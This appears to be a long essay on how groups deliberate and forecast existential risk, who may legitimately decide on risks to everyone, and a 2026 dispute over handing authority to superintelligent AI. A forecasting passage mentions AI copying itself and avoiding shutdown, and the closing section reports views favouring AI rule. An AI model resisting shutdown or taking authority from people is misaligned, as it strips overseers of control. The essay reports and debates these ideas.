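A vote only combines the judgements people already have, whereas discussion might improve them first. The psychologists David Moshman and Molly Geil tested this in 1998 with a well-known logic puzzle, in which people choose which cards they must turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Of the students working alone, 9% solved it, compared with 75% of small groups. Few people find the right answer themselves, but it is easy to recognise once someone explains it. The even card, for example, doesn't need to be turned over, because nothing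 on its other side could break the rule. This may also be why consulting other people reduced the conjunction fallacy so much in Charness, Karni and Levin's experiment.

Discussion is less reliable when nobody can demonstrate the answer. In 1961 James Stoner asked business students how much risk someone should take in situations such as leaving a secure job for a promising new company. After discussing the cases, groups recommended riskier choices than their members had on their own. In later experiments, groups that began cautious usually became more cautious. This tendency of groups to move further in the direction they already lean is called group polarisation.

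The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, with David Schkade and Reid Hastie, found the same thing when people discussed a global danger. They gathered about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, and had them discuss three issues in small groups from their own city. One was whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming. The Boulder groups grew more favourable to the treaty and the Colorado Springs groups more hostile, even in the opinions members gave privately afterwards. Opinions within each group also became more alike, and the gap between the two cities widened.

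Part of the explanation is that a group with a shared leaning mostly hears arguments for one side. Suppose each member knows three reasons to support a treaty and one reason to oppose it, and different members know different ones. After discussion, everyone has heard many new reasons for the treaty and few against it, and may reasonably become more confident. People also like to hold views their group admires, so they adjust their position when they learn where the others stand. We should expect both effects in a forum where nearly everyone fears AI and in a company where nearly everyone is building it.

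### Following other people

People can also go wrong together without discussing anything, just by watching each other's choices. The economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt showed this with two urns. Urn A contained two balls marked A and one marked B, and urn B contained two Bs and one A. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Participants then took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back and announcing which urn they thought it was. If the first two people both say "A", the third should say "A" even after drawing a B, because two signals outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade, and cascades formed in most of the rounds where they were possible.

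Each ball points to the right urn two-thirds of the time. If everyone reasons well, and people trust their own ball when the evidence is tied, the queue eventually settles on the wrong urn one time in five, however long it is. If 101 people instead voted in writing, each going only by their own ball, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. The queue does worse because announcements in a cascade stop carrying new information after the first few, even though the people making them are reasoning sensibly.

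Estimates can lose their independence in a similar way. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked students in Zurich factual questions, such as the length of Switzerland's border, and let some of them see other people's answers before answering again. Those students' answers moved closer together without becoming more accurate overall, and the students grew more confident. Agreement among people who have read each other's estimates of extinction risk is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

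Some people go along with a group even though they can see that it is wrong. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, a student said which of three lines matched a fourth, after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. People almost never made a mistake alone, but with the actors present they gave the wrong answer about 37% of the time. Roughly a quarter of participants never gave in, and a single ally made it much easier to resist. The chance of a catastrophe is far harder to judge than the length of a line, so people have more reason to doubt their own judgement of it.

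### Deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies

This does not mean that groups must polarise. The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to avoid polarisation. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, give them briefing papers that experts on different sides have checked, and split them into mixed groups with moderators. The groups agree on questions to put to a panel of competing experts. At the end, everyone fills in the original survey again in private. In the Colorado experiment, by contrast, the groups were like-minded, had no experts to question and had to try to reach a joint decision.

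Participants in deliberative polls often change their views substantially. Texas electricity companies held eight such polls with their customers between 1996 and 1998, and the share of participants willing to pay a little more each month for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. In *America in One Room*, a 2019 poll of more than 500 voters, Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. A successor on climate and energy brought together 962 Americans online in 2021, with a control group that answered the same questions without deliberating. Participants changed their views on most of the 72 proposals, and members of both parties generally moved towards doing more about climate change.

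A citizens' assembly also uses a random sample, but asks its members for recommendations. Climate Assembly UK met over six weekends in 2020. Its organisers sent 30,000 invitations and chose 108 people who matched the population on traits such as age, education and concern about climate change. Members heard from scientists, campaigners and industry, then voted in secret. Four in five supported taxes on flying that rise as people fly more often and further. Parliament had already set the target of net zero emissions by 2050 and members recommended ways to meet it, so their votes can't show whether discussion would have persuaded them to adopt the target.

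Large public forums on AI have so far dealt with everyday uses. In 2023 Stanford and Meta, which develops AI, held a forum on how chatbots should behave for about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A sample of the public that spent a weekend discussing extinction might respond as people do to climate policy, or it might stay as divided as the specialists are.

There is less evidence about how long the changes last. A year after *America in One Room*, Fishkin and colleagues found that participants still voted differently from the control group. They attribute this to greater interest in politics, so it doesn't show that participants kept the policy opinions they held at the end of the weekend. The changes also don't automatically spread to people who didn't take part. In 2020, a French assembly of 150 citizens proposed lowering the motorway speed limit to 110 km/h,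 and about three-quarters of the public opposed it.

Deliberative polls are good evidence that ordinary people can learn about a technical subject and change their minds without splitting into hostile groups. It is harder to tell whether their new opinions are more accurate, because researchers usually have no correct answers to compare them with.

### The Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute used the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to try to bring disagreeing specialists together and measure the result. It recruited 169 people. About half were experts on dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI, and the others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made their own forecasts on 59 questions. They then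 debated in separate teams of experts and superforecasters and forecast again. Finally, each team of superforecasters merged with a team of experts for another round.

Forecasters can't be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting human extinction. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) explains how the organisers of a forecasting tournament tried to get round this problem. They paid participants for arguments that persuaded others, for accurate forecasts of smaller events that might precede extinction, and for guessing what other participants would predict. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

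The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and of extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI, where the experts' median for extinction was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. This suggests that a general sense of how dangerous the world is influenced their answers, along with evidence about each danger.

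Four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the two sides. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that "neither side materially moved the other's views", although the organisers paid participants to share their best arguments. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that people who start from the same probabilities, reason perfectly and know each other's current estimates can't go on disagreeing. These participants knew a good deal about each other's estimates, so they must have started from different probabilities or reasoned imperfectly, or both. Karger and colleagues suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views when the risk of an embarrassing score was far enough in the future. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about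 the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

The tournament may have been a poor test of argument. Participants complained that it covered too many questions and that long comment threads were a bad way to discuss difficult ones. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the discussion had achieved most of what it could within a couple of weeks. Many of his colleagues dismissed recent AI progress as hype, and he never got them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Some 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk very seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The gap between the groups therefore partly reflects who agreed to take part.

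### What the scores showed

By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems actually went on to achieve:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Broad academic knowledge (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
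| Understanding long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Both also overestimated progress in green technology, experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts may simply have expected faster change in everything, which would have made them more accurate than superforecasters on AI and less accurate on hydrogen. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

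The results supported Condorcet's idea fairly well. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. But a simple rule that extended recent trends was at least as accurate as the median, and taking the median couldn't correct an error about AI that nearly everyone had made.

Forecasters have kept making that error. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored newer predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI system's solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026.

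The scores don't show that the experts are right about extinction too. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of existential risk. Predicting how capable AI will become is a different problem from predicting whether it will kill everyone. When superforecasters assumed that human-level AI would exist by 2070, their median estimate for extinction rose only to 1%. Even after several years of rapid progress, the experts cited in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gave a catastrophe involving AI only a 0.3% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by mid-century. A person who underestimated AI in 2022 has good reason to be less confident in their view of its dangers, but that doesn't settle how much higher their estimate should be.

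### What the two sides disagree about

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a narrower subject. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, it recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. They read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Even this small movement wasn't all due to argument. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

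Participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether independent testers would report that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The groups disagreed much less about the very long term. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by about 2045, and the sceptics by about 2450.

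A voter might not need the two groups to agree. One sceptic thought that a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity should lead to the same policy, because both were "too damn high". That is reasonable for precautions with few downsides, but not for something as drastic as a long halt to AI development.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) traces disputes about existential risk from AI mostly to different beliefs about causes and the future, rather than different values. The researchers used interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast, which has featured many prominent optimists and pessimists. They used language models to break each guest's argument into its premises, compare more than 9,000 pairs of opposing arguments, and look for the disagreements that gave rise to the others. About 40% of these were about causes, such as whether good AI systems could contain a bad one.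 Another 26% were about forecasts, 19% were about present facts, and only 11% were about values. For instance, Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligent AI can't be controlled, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will advance slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether we could recover from a failure.

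Koçak and colleagues see some hope in this, because research can narrow disagreements about causes and time can show which forecasts were right. They also worry that these disagreements will harden into conflicts of identity. However, podcast guests mostly discuss what AI will do, which can hide differences in their values. If the same people had to decide how much economic growth to give up for a small reduction in risk, they might find they also disagree about future generations. The study also measures what people say in public, which may differ from their reasons for holding their beliefs.

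### An evening at Harvard

Most voters haven't spent months thinking about extinction, and people with less settled opinions may be easier to persuade. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and the study, argued for 13 minutes that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Greg Kestin, the study's other author, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

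About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. The question was how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 people didn't change their answer; 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs, and none raised it. People also became more confident in their answers, especially the newcomers.

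This audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and even before it started, their median estimate was far above the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a similar question. The study had no control group and no follow-up a month later. Some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to Soares. The audience also leaned towards worry at the start and left more worried, which fits group polarisation, though the study can't distinguish that from people learning something true.

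Newcomers' views shifted more than those of people who knew the subject, as we would expect if the newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time. We should also expect many of them to become less worried after hearing a persuasive sceptic. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read them. At Harvard, people who knew more about the subject were not significantly more worried before the talk.

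### Deliberating with AI systems

In 2026 much of the public can discuss a catastrophe with an AI system at any time. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters did, and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Persuading people by stealth seems much harder. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

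A campaign on either side of the existential risk debate could therefore change many minds with an openly partisan chatbot. But an earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that the methods that made AI systems more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Conversations with AI can also change how people feel about their political opponents without changing their opinions. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans talk to a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one party. When the chatbot claimed to support the other party but agreed with participants on an issue, the gap between how warmly they felt towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 11%. Their views on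 the issue stayed the same, and the effect had worn off when the researchers asked again at least four weeks later.

AI could improve deliberation, for instance by explaining technical evidence or finding the strongest objection to what someone believes. It can also make forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) found that the best systems were about as accurate as superforecasters on its test questions. But those questions are answered soon enough to score, and a good record on them is no better evidence of accuracy about extinction for an AI than for a human forecaster.

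If everyone consults the same AI system, they will also share its errors. Suppose 101 citizens are each independently right 60% of the time, and all of them switch to following an AI that is right 80% of the time. Each citizen's judgement improves, but the accuracy of their majority falls from 98% to 80%. Citizens who already shared most of their errors would lose less from the switch, and might gain. The organisers of an assembly could keep some of the benefit of independence by having members record their own estimates before they consult an AI or each other, and by giving different groups different systems. Systems trained on much the same text may still make many of the same mistakes.

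## Who has the right to decide about risks to everyone

Nobody has yet shown great skill in predicting extinction. But if a council had been right for decades about which technologies were dangerous and which precautions worked, many people would feel that it should make the decisions. Philosophers call rule by those who know best "epistocracy", and it is the closest idea in political theory to putting the unbiased agent in charge.

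### The case for expert rule

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen sets out the argument for epistocracy in *Estlund on Epistocracy*. It has three premises:

- Political questions have true answers.
- Only a small elite knows them.
- If these questions have true answers, the people who know them should rule.

Letting experts decide is attractive by analogy with medicine, where we don't vote on how to treat a dying patient. Milder versions of this idea keep elections, as in John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people more votes than others. Existential risk seems to strengthen the case, because voters can usually replace a bad government after a few years but could not correct a decision that led to extinction.

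The first two premises are hard to deny altogether, though defenders of democracy have often attacked them. Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, grants both and rejects the third. He calls inferring that someone may rule because they know best the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors know more than their patients, but their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most citizens have never consented to their government.

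If knowledge gave people the right to rule, believers in the true religion would be entitled to govern everyone else. An atheist could object that he doesn't recognise the pope as an expert on God's will. Estlund thinks this objection has force even if the pope is right. He proposes that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view, which includes many mistaken views but excludes crazy and vicious ones. Someone who thinks their own race should rule the others, for example, can't block a justification by rejecting it.

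Estlund defended this in an online exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan on Cato Unbound (2006). Caplan had argued that economists understand economic policy better than voters do, and had checked that the difference didn't come from economists' income, race or sex. Estlund answered that educated people might share some other trait that distorts their moral judgement and that nobody has thought to check for. His objection required only that a reasonable citizen could suspect this, not that it was true.

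Caplan pointed out that majorities boss people around too, which Estlund conceded in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006). In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan added that "because I know best" sounds like a better reason for ruling than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test assumes the democracy it is supposed to justify. This suspicion has some merit, because the test depends on which views count as qualified, and Estlund leaves the details open.

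### Why a wrong decision can still bind people

Even if knowledge doesn't justify rule, fairness alone doesn't either, because tossing a coin is fair and nobody thinks a government could pass laws that way. Estlund concludes that democracy's authority depends partly on its tendency to get things right. He compares it to a jury trial. After a properly conducted trial, the jailer must hold a convicted person even if the jury made a mistake, because trials weigh evidence and do much better than chance. He argues that democratic laws bind people in the same way, even if some panel of experts would have made fewer mistakes, so a citizen must still pay a tax that is unfairly high.

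He adds that there must be limits, and his example assumes that the tax leaves the citizen enough for a decent life. Existential risk tests those limits. Suppose a parliament votes, after a full debate, to allow an experiment with a one in ten chance of killing everyone. It is hard to believe that the losing side has a duty to let the experiment go ahead, as it would with a tax. But if the vote doesn't bind them, they may be entitled to stop the experiment, not to take over the government. Even this exception is dangerous, because people who overestimate an experiment's risk will feel just as entitled to stop it.

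Brennan has a different reply to Estlund, which Caplan recounts in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Brennan thinks uninformed and irrational people should not be allowed to vote. His argument does not require experts to have a special claim to power, only that incompetent people have no right to impose their decisions on others. For example, a defendant could reasonably object to a jury that had slept through the evidence.

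This avoids the fallacy, but somebody still has to decide who is competent. A test of competence on existential risk would have no known correct answers to grade against. Testing short-term forecasting skill instead wouldn't solve the problem, because in the Persuasion Tournament that skill was almost unrelated to people's estimates of extinction risk. An exam on the views of leading specialists would mostly measure agreement with those specialists.

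### Finding the expert

People may also be unable to tell who the experts are, which is a problem for expert rule regardless of Estlund's test. Viehoff (2016) argues in *Authority and Expertise* that obeying an expert is worthwhile only if it makes up for one's own unreliability, and that it can do so only if one can identify the expert.

Deferring to experts helps only if you can identify them often enough. Suppose you judge a question correctly 60% of the time, a real expert 90% and a charlatan 30%. If you pick the expert over the charlatan four times in five, following your choice makes you right 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of the time. If you pick the expert only two times in five, you will be right 54% of the time, which is worse than trusting your own judgment.

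People can often identify experts without sharing their skill. Someone who can't make shoes can still tell whether a pair fits. But Viehoff thinks people can't identify moral experts this way, because the only way to check someone's past moral judgements is to compare them with your own. People with different values will therefore choose different experts, while a government needs most of its citizens to accept the same ones.

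His argument allows experts a lot of authority on questions of fact. When a passenger has a heart attack on a plane, the others should do as a doctor on the flight tells them. They already have a duty to save the passenger, and the doctor only tells them how. Similarly, if a legislature has decided to limit the spread of an infection, citizens may have a duty to follow the chief scientist's instructions. Astronomers could have this kind of authority on an asteroid's orbit, and they can prove their expertise by predicting where the asteroid will appear next week. That authority doesn't extend to who should pay for the rocket, or which continent should bear the risk if the rocket only partly works.

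A democracy can also choose to give experts power. Many countries let an independent central bank set interest rates, within a mandate that the legislature wrote and can change. A safety agency with the power to license dangerous experiments could work the same way. Its authority would come from the legislature, which would create it partly for its expertise.

### The techno-utopian approach

Whoever advises such an agency will influence which dangers it looks for. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp argue that people who study existential risk have let a single moral outlook, which they call the techno-utopian approach, decide this. It combines utilitarianism and transhumanism with strong longtermism, the view that in some situations people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effects on the far future. Together, these beliefs imply that the future is enormously more valuable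 than the present. Bostrom concluded that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. He also counts permanent technological stagnation as an existential disaster, which puts a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone.

Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people share this outlook. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association found that 90% were men. Nobody has surveyed a representative sample of the world's population about the whole outlook. The researchers who hold it work mainly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires have paid for much of their work. Cremer and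 Kemp accept that a rare view may be correct, but they object to a few people making choices for humanity based on a view that most of humanity might reject.

Cremer and Kemp argue that even if scholars only give advice, governments listen to it, and mention that a report by the United Nations Secretary-General adopted the idea of existential risk. The advice can also depend on values that its readers don't notice. In *The Precipice*, Ord ranks AI as the greatest danger of the century and recommends research on making advanced AI safe, rather than delaying or stopping it. Someone who doesn't think humanity's potential depends on advanced technology might well prefer a delay.

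Bostrom's definition of existential risk can make this worse, because it counts a permanent halt to technological development as a catastrophe. If powerful technologies are very dangerous, that rules out the obvious response of not building them, and leaves building them and then controlling people tightly enough to prevent misuse. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom considered what it would take to survive a technology that let almost anyone destroy a city. One possibility was for everybody to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while officials watched for dangerous behaviour and could send police or drones.

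Cremer and Kemp don't believe technology is so hard to stop. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon over enemy supply lines during the Vietnam War, and a 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification seems to have curtailed further research. This one success counts against treating a halt to AI as impossible, though it doesn't show that governments could achieve one, because AI is far more profitable than weather modification.

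### Their remedies, and the replies

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the likelihood of extinction separately from the questions of how bad it would be and what kind of future is worth having. They also want researchers to state their moral assumptions, recruit people with different backgrounds and values, and learn from climate science and disaster research. Most importantly, they want citizens' assemblies to examine proposed policies and the wider public to approve them. Kemp, Xu and colleagues make a similar proposal for assessments of catastrophic climate change.

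Advocates of involving the public give three reasons: survival is a shared project, diverse groups make better judgements, and voters would block extreme measures. The second reason holds only when people make different errors, which is doubtful for dangers nobody has experienced. The third is stronger. Citizens would be very unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a space-faring utopia, since they might be among the billion. But voters could also block a necessary measure that demanded great sacrifice, and using a citizens' assembly wouldn't rule that out.

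One reply to the charge of unrepresentativeness is that people can want to prevent extinction without having a techno-utopian outlook. The forum essay *Existential risk as common cause* gives the example of someone who thinks only art makes life worth living. Extinction would end all art, so this person has a reason to prevent it. The same is true of people who care most about friendship, knowledge, justice or almost anything else that needs people. In *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch likewise calls existential safety a "broadly agreeable" cause that doesn't depend on longtermism.

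The essay lists many exceptions. Some people put those close to them before any number of strangers. Others think their ethical duty is to live by a value such as honesty, not to maximise the amount of it in the world. People who think life contains more bad than good may not want it to continue. One reader observed that the argument also works in reverse, because extinction would end all cruelty and injustice too.

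Still, the argument answers much of the complaint. Cremer and Kemp agree that very different moral theories condemn extinction, and they suggest that some researchers study only extinction. But agreeing that extinction is bad doesn't tell a government how much to spend on preventing it or how much freedom to give up. The art lover and the transhumanist might both fear AI but disagree about whether to ban it. Shulman and Thornley's proposal to limit spending to what citizens are willing to pay would settle the budget, but not who may restrict people's freedom.

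### Emergency powers

One familiar way for governments to avoid such arguments is to declare an emergency. Hobson and Corry examine a proposal by the political scientist Nathan Sears to treat humanity's survival as a matter of security. Sears knew that calling something a threat to survival can be used to justify exceptional measures, and thought this could give existential risks the urgency they deserve.

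Hobson and Corry worry about applying this way of thinking, which developed in response to threats to nations, to risks to humanity. A threat is direct and close, like an army on the border, and the emergency can end when the army leaves. A risk may never be realised, but there is always some chance that someone will build a deadly pathogen. An emergency that lasts as long as the risk could therefore be permanent and extend to any laboratory or computer where the danger might begin. There is no world government to declare such an emergency, so powerful states would do it, using security services built to protect national interests, and would describe those interests as humanity's.

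Some historical evidence supports this fear. Cremer and Kemp mention the Patriot Act, which the US Congress passed 45 days after the attacks of September 2001 and which underpinned years of mass surveillance. Nuclear weapons led the United States to give the president alone the power to launch an attack that could kill tens of millions. Cremer and Kemp also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive had more emergency powers, even after the researchers accounted for the disaster's size and severity. The study can't prove that the powers caused the deaths, since countries with strong emergency powers may differ in other ways, but it undermines the assumption that such powers save lives.

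Some dangers leave too little time for debate. A government may have to close an airport within hours of an outbreak, but a legislature can decide in advance who may close it, for how long, and which court can reopen it. Most existential risks, including an asteroid due in twelve years, leave time to make such rules.

### Populism

A public that distrusts officials might choose leaders who handle catastrophes badly. Andrew Leigh, a member of the Australian parliament, argues this in his 2021 book *What's the Worst That Could Happen?* and in an article for the Lowy Institute, a think tank. He defines populism as the belief that politics is a conflict between a pure people and a vile elite. He reports that the number of populist leaders in office has quintupled since 1990. Most are on the right, and he says they demonise intellectuals, immigrants and the international order.

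Leigh thinks this raises every catastrophic risk at once. Preventing a pandemic requires respect for scientists, and preventing nuclear war requires agreements between countries. He blames populists for making COVID-19 much worse, and Donald Trump for increasing nuclear and climate risks by withdrawing from the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement. He expects a treaty on AI safety to be nearly impossible if populists are in charge. According to a review for the Independent Institute, he believes individuals underestimate extreme events, so people need a well-functioning government to prepare for them.

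The mechanism is plausible, but Leigh supports it with examples instead of a comparison between populist governments and others. Non-populist governments built the nuclear arsenals and also made serious mistakes with COVID-19. Distrust of elites could even help if those elites were running a dangerous experiment. That depends on whether distrust leads voters to demand better evidence or to ignore evidence altogether.

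Leigh's remedies are good jobs in places that technology has disrupted, accessible education, and electoral reforms that bring results closer to the popular will. He wants to win people back to a more careful kind of politics without taking power away from them. Expert rule could easily make the problem worse, because an unelected council would give populists a real elite to campaign against.

### People who cannot vote

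Even a perfectly run national election leaves out most of the people whose lives are at stake. Americans make up about 4% of the world's population, so if the United States allowed a technology that could kill everyone, about 96% of the possible victims would have no vote on it. Children have no vote either, although they have more years to lose than their parents.

These people at least exist. Foreigners can say what they want, and their governments can negotiate for them. The demographer Paul Demeny suggested letting parents cast votes for their children, and older teenagers could simply vote for themselves. Future people can't be consulted at all, and philosophers and governments have proposed several substitutes:

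- A commissioner can examine policies on their behalf. Wales has had one since 2016, who advises public bodies but can't overrule them. Israel's parliament created a stronger office in 2001, which could ask for time to examine a bill before legislators voted, and let it lapse after five years.
- Some legislators could represent the future. Andrew Dobson proposed that environmental campaigners elect them.
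- Tyler John and William MacAskill proposed a second legislative chamber of citizens chosen by lot, with a duty to consider future generations.
- A minority could gain the power to delay. Kristian Skagen Ekeli would let a third of legislators postpone a bill that might seriously harm future people until after the next election, or force a referendum on it.

Representatives normally have a right to speak for people because those people chose them and can dismiss them, but future people can do neither. So none of these bodies can gain legitimacy from the people it claims to represent. Its members will inevitably act on their own idea of what future people want, and a transhumanist commissioner would act very differently from a conservationist one.

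Future people are harder to represent when the risk is extinction. A commissioner for pensions or forests can assume that somebody will be alive in 2150 to benefit from them. If humanity dies out, there will be no future people whose wishes the commissioner failed to respect. To give future people weight in a decision about extinction, the commissioner must count people who might never exist, and careful reasoners disagree about whether such people count. Giving each of them a vote would be absurd in any case, because whoever cast those votes on their behalf would rule. With a trillion possible people, the 8 billion living ones would have less than 1% of the votes.

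Estlund's approach suggests a more modest test, which is whether a proposal improves the living electorate's decisions in a way that citizens with different values could accept. An adviser passes fairly easily because nobody has to obey its advice. Ekeli's delay also does well, since elected legislators use it and voters have the last word, though it could be disastrous if the delayed bill were itself an urgent precaution. A randomly chosen chamber might pass if it could only revise or delay laws. Dobson's seats fail because they commit the expert/boss fallacy again, giving one political movement extra votes on the ground that it knows what the future needs. Living foreigners have a much clearer complaint than the ones these proposals address, and a treaty could give their governments a real say.

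### Giving decisions to superintelligent AI

In November 2026 AI companies began to dispute the idea of the agent without bias. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for the news site Axios, that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The reasoning resembles the case for expert rule. Once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide seems irrational or even unethical.

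Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in humans. He also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. Anthropic answered that Amodei has often publicly supported human control, and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

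Leaders of rival companies objected to the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, also of OpenAI, had spoken at Harvard in October about a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the main force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

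Some people accept rule by AI because they fear extinction. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI lab who expected AI to rule over people permanently. He didn't want this, but thought it much better than everyone dying. His reasoning holds only if those are the only two options. He had said that nobody could now stop superintelligence, which is the kind of assumption about technology that Cremer and Kemp criticise.

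Amodei replied to the Axios report the same day. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek), Castro (2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and that neither efficiency nor security could ever justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He compared AI rule to autocracy, which he argued would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. Axios stood by its report.

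Amodei complained that the report had confused governing society with completing tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, adds that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. The Straits Times (2026), in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, noted that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

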